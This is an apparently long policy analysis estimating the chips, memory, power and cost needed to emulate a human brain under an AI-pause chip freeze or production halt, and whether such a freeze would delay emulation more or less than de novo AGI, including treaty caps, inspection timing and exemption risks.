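| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | $3 × 10³² | 7 × 10¹⁸ TW | 5 × 10²⁰ times |

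The figure for the world's stock is inferred from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the United States could most easily assemble a large emulation machine from existing chips.

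A single cluster could already hold a spiking model in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100s and planned to double. Its original chips have a total of 8 petabytes of memory, the same amount the roadmap gives for a spiking model, and newer sites are larger. An electrophysiological model running at normal speed would need a hundred clusters of Colossus's original size, or twice all the computing power Google owns.

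Power sets similar limits. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. The electrophysiological model's chips alone would therefore use more electricity than the city. Servers and cooling can nearly double the power an H100 needs. With that doubling, the model's electricity would cost about $12 billion a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The spiking model's electricity would cost about $120 million a year, a small sum compared with the price of its chips. Level 6's chips alone would need about twice the world's average electricity output.

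### Why memory requires more chips than arithmetic

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses need 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory, and that updating them takes 1 to 10 million operations a second. Emulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons would therefore require 90 to 900 H100s for the arithmetic, but 1,100 to 108,000 for the memory.

One million neurons per H100, or 80 kilobytes per neuron, is a cautious round estimate. A human brain would then need 86,000 chips, which would cost $2.7 billion and draw 60 megawatts. That is about 85 times the thousand or so chips needed for the arithmetic alone at the spiking level. Asimov Press gives a lower estimate of 20,000 GPUs for the simplest human model, or about 19 kilobytes per neuron on H100s. Most of the difference is in how much information each synapse is assumed to need. With 2,000 synapses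 per neuron, 19 kilobytes allows fewer than 10 bytes per synapse, while 80 kilobytes allows 40, which leaves more room for the slow changes that underlie learning.

The 85-fold gap exists because Nvidia designed the H100 for a different kind of work. An H100 can do about 12,400 operations a second for every byte of memory, while a spiking brain model with 80 kilobytes per neuron needs only about 145. Enough H100s to hold the model would therefore provide 85 times as much arithmetic as it needs.

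The speed column is also too optimistic. An H100 reaches 990 trillion FLOP/s only when it multiplies large grids of numbers, as AI models do. Brain simulations mostly follow irregular connections between neurons, so they use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which perform about 67 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the spiking model needs 15,000 chips for speed, still well below the number it needs for memory, but the electrophysiological model needs 150 million, more than seven times the world's stock.

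The other limit is memory bandwidth. Reading 2.1 petabytes of synapses a thousand times a second takes about 630,000 H100s, even if each chip reads at its top rate of 3.35 terabytes a second. That would cost $20 billion. The Fudan University simulation suggests a similar scale. Running it in real time would take about 910,000 of the older GPUs it used if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, and about 3.2 million with a realistic number of synapses. H100s are faster than those GPUs, but a program that used their bandwidth inefficiently could still need hundreds of thousands of them.

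A simple human model might need from 20,000 to more than 600,000 chips, depending largely on the software. Even 600,000 chips is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

### What better software could save

Event-driven updating, which skips idle synapses, offers the largest saving for simple models. If neurons fire ten times a second, it cuts the bandwidth needed a hundredfold, and about 6,300 H100s could supply that at their top rate. Scattered reads are much slower, but even at a tenth of the top rate, the model would need 63,000 chips for bandwidth, fewer than the 86,000 it may need just to store its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, which would reduce the load further, though some neurons in the cortex average 10 to 20 or more during a task.

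Much of this software does not exist yet. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most GPU programs for simulating brains still lack event-driven operations, and that neuroscientists have only recently begun to use large GPU clusters. AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread one calculation across thousands of chips. Neuroscientists could probably borrow some of their methods, and a chip freeze need not prevent that.

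Lower precision can shrink only some of the data stored for each synapse. Rounding the 37 bits that hold an address would send the signal to the wrong neuron. Halving the other 63 bits cuts total memory by about a third, from 2.1 petabytes to 1.5. Rounding can also interfere with learning, because a synapse stays the same if it should strengthen by less than the smallest step the computer can store.

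In detailed models, the neurons themselves become the main computational load, and event-driven updating helps much less. The programmer has to simplify the neurons instead. One option is the Izhikevich model, which uses two changing quantities and four adjustable settings to reproduce bursts and many other firing patterns. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a coarse version takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with hundreds or more for a neuron with realistic ion channels. However, the model's behaviour can change with the length of the time step, and more accurate versions need many more operations.

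A programmer could also model some regions in less detail than others. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. If simple models were good enough there, an electrophysiological model of the remaining 17 billion would need about a fifth as many chips, or 2 million at top speed. Cutting the compartments from 10,000 per neuron to five would save far more, about 2,000-fold.

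Researchers might replace biological equations with artificial neural networks, which can use the H100's fast circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that learned from 900 minutes of recordings of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and then predicted how neurons would respond to new visual stimuli. But a network that matches only the outputs is a simulation by their definition, not an emulation, and it might not behave as the original brain would in unfamiliar situations.

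Better software alone therefore cannot make a model that needs 10,000 compartments per neuron run on frozen hardware. The large reductions in computation come from leaving out biological detail, and only experiments can show whether an emulation would still be accurate without it.

Existing neuromorphic chips might also help. They keep memory close to their processors and update mainly when signals arrive, much as neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain's neuron count would take 75 such systems, and matching its synapse count would take about 1,300. Manufacturers could keep making these chips under a technology freeze, but might have to stop improving them if regulators classed them as AI chips.

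### Running slowly, and running many times

Running an emulation more slowly reduces the FLOP/s it needs but not the memory. The smallest H100 machine that could hold the roadmap's electrophysiological model has 125,000 chips and costs $3.9 billion. With the chips at top speed, the emulation would run 81 times slower than a living brain, so an emulated researcher would experience about four and a half months during a thirty-year pause. If the model could use only the chips' general-purpose circuits, it would run about 1,200 times slower than a living brain, and the researcher would experience nine days.

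That may be enough to test whether an emulation works, but it is useless for a plan that expects emulated people to solve the alignment problem during the pause. The same approach is even worse at level 6, where the model would fill 12.5 million chips, more than half the world's stock, and would simulate less than two weeks of life in thirty years even at top speed.

Running an emulation faster than real time is also difficult. At a hundred times normal speed, the machine has ten microseconds to compute each simulated millisecond. A message between distant chips in a large data centre can take several of those microseconds, and the chips need a hundred times as much memory bandwidth as they would at normal speed. A simple model might run a few times faster than a person thinks, but frozen hardware probably rules out emulated researchers who do a century's work in a year.

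Developing the first working emulation could use more computing than running it. Suppose a team needs a thousand trial runs, each covering one day of brain time. These would take 2.7 years on a single real-time machine, or 178 years at the Fudan simulation's best speed. Ten real-time machines with 86,000 chips each would finish in about three months, but they would cost $27 billion and use 4 per cent of the world's AI chips. Image analysis to reconstruct the brain's wiring would compete for some of the same hardware.

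Fitting a model to recordings adds to the computing demands. Some newer simulators do this with the method used to train AI models. They compare simulated activity with a recording and work backwards to find which parameters to change. The computer must store or recalculate the network's earlier states to do this, so fitting can take much more memory than an ordinary run.

Researchers would presumably do most of this work on small brains. Asimov Press estimates that the simplest mouse model needs about 20 GPUs, so a cluster of 86,000 could run 4,300 at once. The number of human-scale trials might stay small if the rules for neurons and synapses carry over from mice to people, but each correction may require another human-scale run if human neurons differ in ways that matter.

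Trial runs could also conflict with the law. Scher and colleagues propose banning AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain model running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would pass that threshold in 28 hours. If inspectors counted model fitting as AI training, the cap would stop the work long before hardware limits did.

### How many years of progress a freeze would cost

Speed per dollar grows tenfold in 5.8 years at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, while memory per dollar takes about 27 years to do so at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate of 9 per cent. The next table shows how far a programme with $10 billion to spend on chips, enough for 320,000 H100s, falls short today and how long ordinary progress at these rates would take to close the gap.

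| Level of detail | Shortfall in speed | Years to close it | Shortfall in memory | Years to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 32-fold | 9 | None | 0 |
| 6. Metabolome | 32,000-fold | 26 | 39-fold | 43 |
| 7. Proteome | 320,000-fold | 32 | 390-fold | 69 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 3.2 million-fold | 38 | 3,900-fold | 96 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 3.2 billion-fold | 55 | 39,000-fold | 123 |
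| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10²²-fold | 130 | 10¹⁰-fold | 269 |

The longer periods only express the size of the gap, since nobody can know whether chips would keep improving for a century. Level 5 would also take almost seven years longer if its calculations had to run on general-purpose circuits. The memory figures may be too pessimistic, because ordinary server memory costs much less per byte than memory on an AI chip, and a slow emulation could use it even though it is slower.

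For this programme, a technology freeze would make the greatest difference at level 5, electrophysiology, which it can't afford today but could expect to afford within about 9 to 16 years if chips kept improving. The programme can already run a spiking model, and level 6 would probably stay out of reach throughout a twenty-year pause even without a freeze. For a much richer programme, the freeze would matter most at a higher level. With $300 billion, the wait for level 6 speed would fall to about 17 years, and the programme would need only a modest further gain in memory.

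The date of the freeze therefore matters a great deal for detailed models. The hardware for electrophysiology would cost $316 billion if chips were frozen now, or between $100 billion and $160 billion after a decade of cheaper production. It would cost about $43 billion if the freeze came in 2031, and $6 billion if it came in 2036. The date matters much less for the 86,000-chip spiking model, whose cost would fall only from $2.7 billion to $1.1 billion with ten more years of slow progress in memory.

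The H100 is also already slightly behind the standard a freeze would preserve. The Decoder reports that Nvidia now gets most of its AI revenue from the newer B300 and less than 10 per cent from the H100. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 24,000 of them could hold a model that fills 86,000 H100s.

### When chips wear out under a production halt

A production halt fixes the number of chips as well as their quality, so its date matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A halt at the start of that year would have left about 7 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million. If the stock tripled again before a halt, there would be 60 million.

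The chips would then begin to fail with no replacements. Asimov Press puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. This emulation would be a generic model, without a particular person's memories. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also predicts a wait of a few decades. Nobody has kept a large fleet of AI chips running for that long, so the failure rates below are assumptions. The table shows how many of 20 million chips would survive at those rates.

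| Chips failing each year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 million | 7.2 million | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 7 million | 2.4 million | 850,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 million | 230,000 | 25,000 |

A model that needs 86,000 chips could run for decades if few chips failed and the government could obtain enough of them. At a failure rate of 20 per cent a year, the world would have too few working chips after about 24 years. Simulating electrophysiology at normal speed needs at least half the original stock, so even in the best case it would become impossible after 13 years at a 5 per cent failure rate, and after about three years at 20 per cent. Real failure rates would probably rise as the chips aged, which would shorten the longer estimates.

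A single machine with 86,000 chips would be hard to keep running. If 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, it would lose about one an hour. Each failure would erase the current state of a million neurons. Operators would have to save copies of the whole emulation often and, after each failure, swap in a spare chip and restart from the last copy.

A government could greatly reduce the problem of chip wear by setting chips aside. Heat and electric current cause much of the wear, so chips in dry storage should age far more slowly than chips in use. Storing 200,000 H100s at the start of a halt would cost about $6 billion. Factories could still make replacement fans, power supplies and cables, but replacing an H100's memory would be much harder because the memory sits in the same package as the processor.

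### Which levels would be within reach

The last table combines these estimates, assuming scientists have already learned how to build the model. "Feasible" means one government could run it at normal speed for less than about $30 billion. "Marginal" means it would take a large share of the world's AI chips or would run up to about a hundred times slower. Anything beyond that counts as impossible.

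| Level of detail | Technology freeze | Production halt lasting 20 years | Removal of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| Spiking neurons, or about five compartments each | Feasible | Feasible, more safely with stored chips | Impossible |
| Hundreds of compartments, as in the mouse cortex model | Marginal | Marginal | Impossible |
| Electrophysiology with 10,000 compartments | Marginal | Marginal at best | Impossible |
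| Metabolome and finer | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The row for hundreds of compartments relies on the mouse simulation that the University of Electro-Communications helped to lead. Simulating the human cortex at that level of detail would take about 400,000 H100s running at top speed, or 6 million if it ran on their general-purpose circuits. The chips might cost a government between $13 billion and almost $190 billion, and a strict yearly limit on new chips could force it to take most of the chips it needs from existing owners.

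The removal column depends on how old the remaining chips are. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation on Japan's K computer, which used 45-nanometre processors. These are older than the 28-nanometre generation, where the MIRI draft's definition of advanced chips begins. The simulation modelled a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion simple neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 processors. If run time grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a whole brain would run about 18,000 times slower than real time, taking five hours to simulate one second. To run even this simple model of a whole brain no more than 100 times slower than real time, a government would need about 180 machines the size of the K computer.

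## Whether a chip freeze delays emulation more than artificial general intelligence

A chip freeze would slow both emulation and de novo AGI. Supporters of a pause who are counting on emulation need to know which one it would slow more. A freeze that delayed AGI by twenty years and emulation by five would help them. If those numbers were reversed, the freeze would make AGI more likely to come first.

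### Gwern's argument

In 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that slower chip progress would reduce the chances of emulation arriving before artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that people who think emulation is possible generally regard it as fairly straightforward engineering that takes an enormous amount of computing. AGI designed from scratch might need as much if its designers can do no better than the brain, but it might need far less, because programmers could find efficient methods that evolution missed or that neurons cannot carry out.

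Better hardware therefore mainly helps emulation, while better algorithms and mathematics mainly help AGI. Slower hardware progress makes emulation less likely to come first, and slower software progress makes it more likely. Gwern added that slowing both might postpone emulation, AGI, or both without changing their order.

Gwern presented chip regulation as a way to delay emulation, which might appeal to a government that distrusted emulated minds, thought them dangerous, and preferred AGI built from scratch. He said that whether emulation is desirable is contentious, and he did not claim to have shown that anyone should act on his argument. Pause supporters who favour emulation want it to come before AGI, so if Gwern is right, a chip freeze works against them.

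Some early readers disagreed with him. One thought a chip slowdown was more likely to prevent both technologies than to change their order, since nobody knew the real obstacles to either. Another thought AGI would arrive first with or without a freeze, because engineers usually succeed long before anyone copies nature in detail, and industry was already using AI when nobody could emulate even a flatworm. On this view, a freeze does emulation little harm because it would have come second anyway. A third reader pointed out that copying or borrowing from nature sometimes works better, as when people still use living organisms to make alcohol.

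### How much AGI depends on growing computing

When Gwern wrote, it was reasonable to think that the main obstacle to AGI was a lack of new ideas. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common forecast that hardware to match the brain would become cheap within a few decades and that human-level AI software would follow within about two more. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explained why the two doubted that the software would follow so quickly. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as dramatically. Research often has to happen in sequence, because scientists need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so ten thousand researchers probably cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

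AI's progress since then has depended much more on hardware. Companies have made language models more capable partly by training them with far more computing each year. Finding better methods also requires computing, because researchers usually test an idea by training models that use it.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model for forecasting when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. One of the model's developers used it to get a rough estimate of what would happen if the computing available for training and experiments stopped growing.

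| When computing stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

In this model, a chip freeze delays the automated coder by nine years if it starts in 2027, but by only one year if it starts in 2029. The later freeze causes less delay because companies keep the chips they already have, and by 2029 they have nearly enough computing power to build the automated coder.

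A simplified calculation explains the nine-year delay. The developers estimate that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes AI research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers make it only two or three times as productive. They expect computing power for experiments to grow two- to threefold a year and the workforce to grow 1.5- to twofold. At those rates, the added computing power raises research output by 32 to 55 per cent a year and the added workforce by 10 to 18 per cent, so computing power provides about 70 per cent of the growth.

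If computing stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Over the first twelve years, they would improve at roughly half the normal rate. Developers would also have no extra computing for training models, so AI as a whole would advance at about a quarter of its former speed, taking twelve years to make what was previously three years of progress.

One supporter of limits on AI computing also arrived at a quarter, by guessing that half or slightly more of the progress in methods depends on growing hardware. Others expect a smaller effect. One sceptic thinks existing chips are enough to produce superhuman AI, and that a worldwide halt to chip production would make the remaining time only 1.3 to 3 times as long. All of these figures are estimates, including the 2.5-fold gain from extra computing, which is a judgement based partly on interviews and surveys.

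The nine-year estimate of the delay may also be out of date. The run used the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In 2026, the project reported that his median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only about a year and a half before the automated coder, so the delay might be closer to one year than to nine.

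A technology freeze would slow the growth of computing power much less than it does in the model's runs, because companies could keep buying more of the same chips. If spending kept rising at its recent rate but chips stopped improving, the computing power sold each quarter would still grow about 1.7-fold a year, instead of 2.5-fold. Governments would need a strict yearly ceiling or a production halt to stop the growth altogether.

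### How much emulation depends on growing computing

Gwern's premise that emulation depends mainly on hardware has also become less convincing. Scientists mapped the roundworm's wiring almost forty years ago, and an ordinary laptop could run a simple model of its 300 neurons, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation. Researchers still lack enough data on how its neurons behave. The 2025 survey of the field found the same barrier for brains in general.

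Scanning a brain mostly requires equipment other than chips. By one rough estimate, scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A chip freeze would not stop anyone from building the microscopes or training the workers, but tracing the neurons in the images would still take a lot of computing.

In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, hardware was most often the last requirement to be ready, but that result depends on how quickly he assumed the other work would go. He assumed that serious scanning research would begin at a random time within thirty years and succeed about ten years later on average. He gave neuroscience a much wider range of possible dates, but assumed that researchers would eventually learn to turn a scan into a working model. If neuroscience takes longer than he assumed, hardware is less likely to be the last requirement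 to be ready.

The choice of price data also matters. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the share of successful cases in which hardware came last fell from 56 to 32 per cent, and neuroscience came last in 51 per cent. He then tried a version in which computing improved at a steady but slower rate, the closest his paper comes to a chip slowdown. This moved the median arrival date for emulation from 2064 to 2115, and hardware was usually the last requirement to be ready.

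A technology freeze would restrict emulation more than slow progress would, because a model too large for the frozen chips would stay too large until the freeze ended. If the level of detail needed in Sandberg's futures followed a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level, about 31 per cent of futures would need only spiking neurons or something coarser, which a government could run on today's chips. Another 38 per cent would need electrophysiology, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The remaining 31 per cent would need finer detail, making emulation impossible during the freeze.

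One criticism of Sandberg's main model was that it assumed computing costs would soon reach a permanent floor and project budgets would not grow with the economy. A permanent floor seemed implausible while engineers were free to improve chips, but under a technology freeze, governments would deliberately create something close to one.

### What Bostrom says about the order of arrival

Nick Bostrom thinks hardware progress is probably bad on balance. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes on his book *Superintelligence*, this is partly because abundant hardware lets developers build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. A chip freeze would reduce that danger, but it might also delay emulation, and Bostrom thinks emulation could make the first transition to superintelligence safer.

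He is less sure that getting emulation first would make the whole future safer. Someone might still build de novo AGI later, and humanity would then have to survive a second transition. That transition might be gentler, since emulated people would already be numerous and fast, and might find the new AI easier to control than biological humans would. But two dangerous transitions could cancel out the benefit of a safer first one.

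Bostrom's case for promoting emulation and the worry about a chip freeze are both stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. If AGI is due in five years and emulation in forty, a freeze that delays emulation by another ten years does not change which comes first. That delay matters only if something else, such as a ban on AI research, holds AGI back for decades.

Research on emulation could bring AGI closer. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, another set of notes on the book, quotes Bostrom's view that AI is fairly likely to arrive first even if emulation advances quickly. Scientists who emulate only part of a brain may learn enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Such a system might need much less computing power than a complete emulation, in which case a chip freeze could delay complete emulation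 for decades while doing little to stop neuromorphic AI.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports Bostrom's point that the order in which the parts of emulation arrive also affects how much warning the world gets. If hardware is the last obstacle, Sandberg expects people to see working emulations of small animals well before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure.

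Without a freeze, chips might be so cheap by the time of such a late breakthrough that an organisation could run huge numbers of emulations as soon as the first one worked. In some of Sandberg's more extreme futures, a million dollars' worth of hardware could run billions of them. On frozen chips, even a simple human emulation might need tens of thousands of H100s, so the first working emulation would not immediately lead to a vast population of copies. This is a reason to want a freeze even if it delays emulation.

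Shulman and Sandberg had the same worry about AI. If AI software arrives late, after decades of hardware progress, people could run many copies of the first human-level system at once. Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law as one safeguard, but doubted anyone would want to do it. He also suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation would come first and hardware would set its pace. These two ideas conflict under a chip freeze, because an emulation programme that lacked only better hardware could not get it.

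### Which technology a freeze favours

Gwern's conclusion holds if emulation needs better hardware and AGI needs better ideas, but the result changes if other things limit their progress. In the table, a policy "favours" one technology only in the sense that it delays that technology less than the other.

| What emulation lacks | What de novo AGI lacks | A chip freeze alone favours | A freeze and a ban on AI research favour |
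|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | New ideas | AGI | Neither, as both stall |
| Hardware | Computing | AGI, but by less | Neither, as both stall |
| Scanning and neuroscience | New ideas | Neither | Emulation |
| Scanning and neuroscience | Computing | Emulation | Emulation, by more |

AGI keeps an advantage in the second row because its developers can partly make up for a lack of computing power with better methods. An emulation team can also write better software, but if it leaves out too much biological detail, the emulation will no longer be a copy of the person.

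The last row seems the most likely if simple neurons are enough for a human emulation, because today's chips could run such a model while AI companies still depend on ever more computing. If emulation needs electrophysiology or finer detail, the second row is closer to the truth, at least once scientists have finished the scanning and neuroscience. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, so it is uncertain whether a freeze would favour emulation.

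Even if a freeze delays AGI more than emulation, AGI might still come first. Asimov Press's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. In the AI Futures Model run, superintelligence arrives in 2031 if computing growth continues, about seventeen years earlier. If growth stops at the start of 2027, superintelligence arrives after 2044, which might leave a gap of only a few years. This assumes that the stop does not delay emulation and that the older forecast for the automated coder is right.

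Governments could not easily time the freeze to slow AGI but spare detailed emulation. If they delayed it from 2027 to 2029, chip price-performance would improve about 2.2-fold at the current rate, which would help a team building an electrophysiological model. But in the AI Futures Model, a freeze in 2029 delays the automated coder by only one year, compared with nine years for a freeze in 2027.

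### How a ban on AI research changes the result

Gwern thought that slowing both hardware and software might not change whether emulation or AGI arrives first. That is plausible if the two slowdowns are about equally severe, but a pause with research limits like those in the MIRI draft could stop AI research almost completely while neuroscience continued. AGI would then lose both of its main sources of progress, while emulation would lose only better hardware.

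In the AI Futures Model, about 30 per cent of the growth in research output comes from more staff rather than more computing. That growth would continue under a chip freeze, but an effective research ban would stop most of it. If existing chips were good enough for emulation, scientists could then work through the remaining problems without racing AI companies.

The ban on AI research would have to last for decades, and research is easier to hide than a chip factory. A small team could look for better methods on a modest cluster, and others could use those methods if they leaked. If chips had kept improving, the methods might be enough to build AGI on hardware that many people could afford. A chip freeze would make a leak less dangerous, which could help the pause last longer.

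For an emulation programme, a freeze is worthwhile if it extends the pause by more years than it delays emulation. A freeze would cause almost no delay to emulation with a spiking model, so even a small extension would help. The trade-off is much harder for emulation with an electrophysiological model, because a $10 billion programme that would otherwise wait 9 to 16 years for affordable hardware might never get it under a freeze. Such a programme might reasonably prefer a shorter pause with better chips, provided it expected to finish the scanning and neuroscience before the pause ended.

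A research ban could also slow emulation directly, because scientists use AI to trace neurons in brain images. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have mapped, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, correcting a map of a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people. Emulation therefore needs much better tracing software. A ban could exempt research on this software because it is much more specialised than the general AI systems that worry supporters of a pause.

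Neuromorphic AI would be harder to regulate. Sandberg wrote in 2010 that emulation research might produce insights that speed up AI, which he thought could be relatively good if AI arrived early, while hardware was still scarce. Under a pause, the same insights could help someone build the AI that governments had banned. If governments restricted neuroscience to prevent this, as the MIRI draft might do for connectomics, they would slow the scanning and modelling that emulation needs. Otherwise, they would have to stop people from using neuroscience results to build AI, even though emulation researchers would be studying many of the same things about how the brain computes.

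## Whether an exemption for emulation would make AI computing cheap again

If emulation needs more computing than a chip freeze leaves available, governments could add an exemption that gives an emulation programme chips, or chip development, that nobody else may have. Reserving existing chips for the programme would not make AI computing cheaper. Developing better general-purpose chips for it probably wouldn't lower prices straight away either, but the engineers would learn things that a government could later use to build AI quickly.

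### What each exemption could pass on to AI

Governments could reserve existing chips for emulation or let fabs make extra chips of the frozen kind. They could also pay for new chips, either better general-purpose chips or chips that only simulate neurons. The table shows what AI developers might gain from each policy.

| Exemption | Machine | Manufacturing knowledge and equipment | Designs | Price of AI computing |
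|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve existing chips | Could train AI, but the chips already exist | Nothing new | Nothing new | Rises slightly, if at all |
| Make more frozen chips | Could train AI, and adds to the world's stock | Slightly better use of existing methods | Nothing new | Falls slightly if the order is huge |
| Develop better general chips | Very good at training AI | New methods and tools, if the chips use a new process node | Directly useful for AI | Stays high for one buyer, but could fall fast if others may buy |
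| Develop neuron-only chips | Poor at training today's AI | Nothing new, if the chips use an existing node | Useful mainly for brain-inspired AI | Changes little |

A simple spiking model of a human brain needs 86,000 H100s if each chip holds a million neurons. Reserving that many existing chips for emulation would take 0.4 per cent of the world's stock, which would leave slightly fewer for other users, and nobody would learn to make new kinds of chips.

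**Making more frozen chips.** A technology freeze lets fabs keep making current chips, so this exemption matters only if governments also limit yearly output or have halted production. Making more chips would lower their cost slightly. Suppose that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a chip by 20 per cent, and that the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents roughly equals total output so far. Another 86,000 chips would then cut the cost by about 0.1 per cent. Ten million more, enough to run an electrophysiological model at normal speed, would cut it by about 12 per cent. A bigger worry is that the chips would still exist if the programme ended or failed, so governments would need to agree in advance what to do with them.

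**Developing better general chips.** Brain simulations need chips with more memory, faster access to it and faster links to other chips, and the same improvements would benefit AI training. Asterisk reported, in figures from about 2023, that even the most efficient AI models spent 40 per cent of their training time fetching data from memory. An emulation programme that solved its memory problem would therefore also remove one of the main limits on AI chips.

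Engineers could design a chip that does almost nothing except update neurons and synapses. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) are specialized in this way. Each does one type of computation, and manufacturers put them in cars, medical devices and telephone equipment. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is more flexible because its owner can reconfigure its circuits after buying it.

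An emulation chip should be as inflexible as an ASIC if it is to be of little use to AI developers. But an inflexible chip can run only the kind of neuron model it was designed for. If neuroscientists later found that synapses follow a different rule, the programme might have to start again with a new chip. Engineers who begin early therefore need to make the chip adjustable, which also makes it more useful for AI.

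A neuron-only chip would not need a new process node. According to Asterisk, special-purpose design might make a chip up to ten times faster with the same number of transistors. Those gains come from fitting the circuits to one task, so a chip built for irregular signals between neurons could be bad at multiplying the large grids of numbers that today's AI relies on. It could still be very good at running neuromorphic AI.

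The engineers might also want to try unproven components such as memristors. A memristor's electrical resistance depends on how much charge has already passed through it, somewhat like the way a synapse's strength depends on its past activity. Asterisk estimates that replacing transistors with other kinds of switch could make chips five to a thousand times faster, if it works at all. Those gains might not stay confined to brain simulation. An exemption for neuron-only chips would be much safer if it allowed new designs but kept the ban on new manufacturing methods.

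### How quickly an emulation machine could train an AI

The time an emulation machine would take to reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is:

time = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of H100s × 990 trillion FLOP/s × share of top speed reached)

At half their top speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and reach the cap in about 23 days. A machine with 86,000 H100s reaches it in about 6.5 hours. The table also gives the time to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a training run needs approval.

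| Emulation machine | H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking model, counting arithmetic only | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Simplest human model, by Asimov Press's estimate | 20,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Spiking model with a million neurons per chip | 86,000 | 4 minutes | 6.5 hours | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Electrophysiology at normal speed | 10 million | 2 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

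These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times. The last row is optimistic, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows, and nobody has trained a model on ten million of them.

The times are short partly because the 86,000-chip machine can do about 85 times as much arithmetic per second as the brain model uses. Governments could require chips without the circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which brain simulations mostly cannot use. Without those circuits, the 86,000 chips would take about four days to reach the cap. If officials also limited the whole machine to the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that the spiking model needs, it would take 23 days. An operator might manage to remove a software limit, but could not add circuits that the chips were made without.

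Reaching the cap would break the rule but would not produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the computing used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, a level they did not expect to be dangerous with the training methods of that time. DeepSeek-V3, one of those models, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the 86,000-chip machine could do in 20 hours. Training a more dangerous system might take the machine weeks or months, or much less time if someone had found better training methods.

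Inspectors would still have very little time to react. Under Article X of the draft, the American and Chinese governments must both approve a surprise inspection, and the country concerned then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. By then the 86,000-chip machine could have reached the cap three times. People on site would therefore have to monitor an emulation machine continuously, using instruments, and tell neural simulation from AI training.

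### Why a diverted machine is different from cheap computing

If someone used an emulation machine to train AI, inspectors would know where it was and who ran it. Its 86,000 chips would cost about $2.7 billion, so only a government or a very large company could own one. Cheap computing, by contrast, would let many more people attempt a forbidden run, and inspectors might not know about most of them. Safeguards designed for one large machine, such as a permanent team of inspectors, can't cover thousands of small ones.

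Big AI data centres such as Colossus already carry a risk of diversion. Reserving some of their chips for emulation would add little risk if the same inspection rules applied. However, an emulation programme would probably ask for looser rules, because it might not be able to run its model if inspectors slowed the links between chips.

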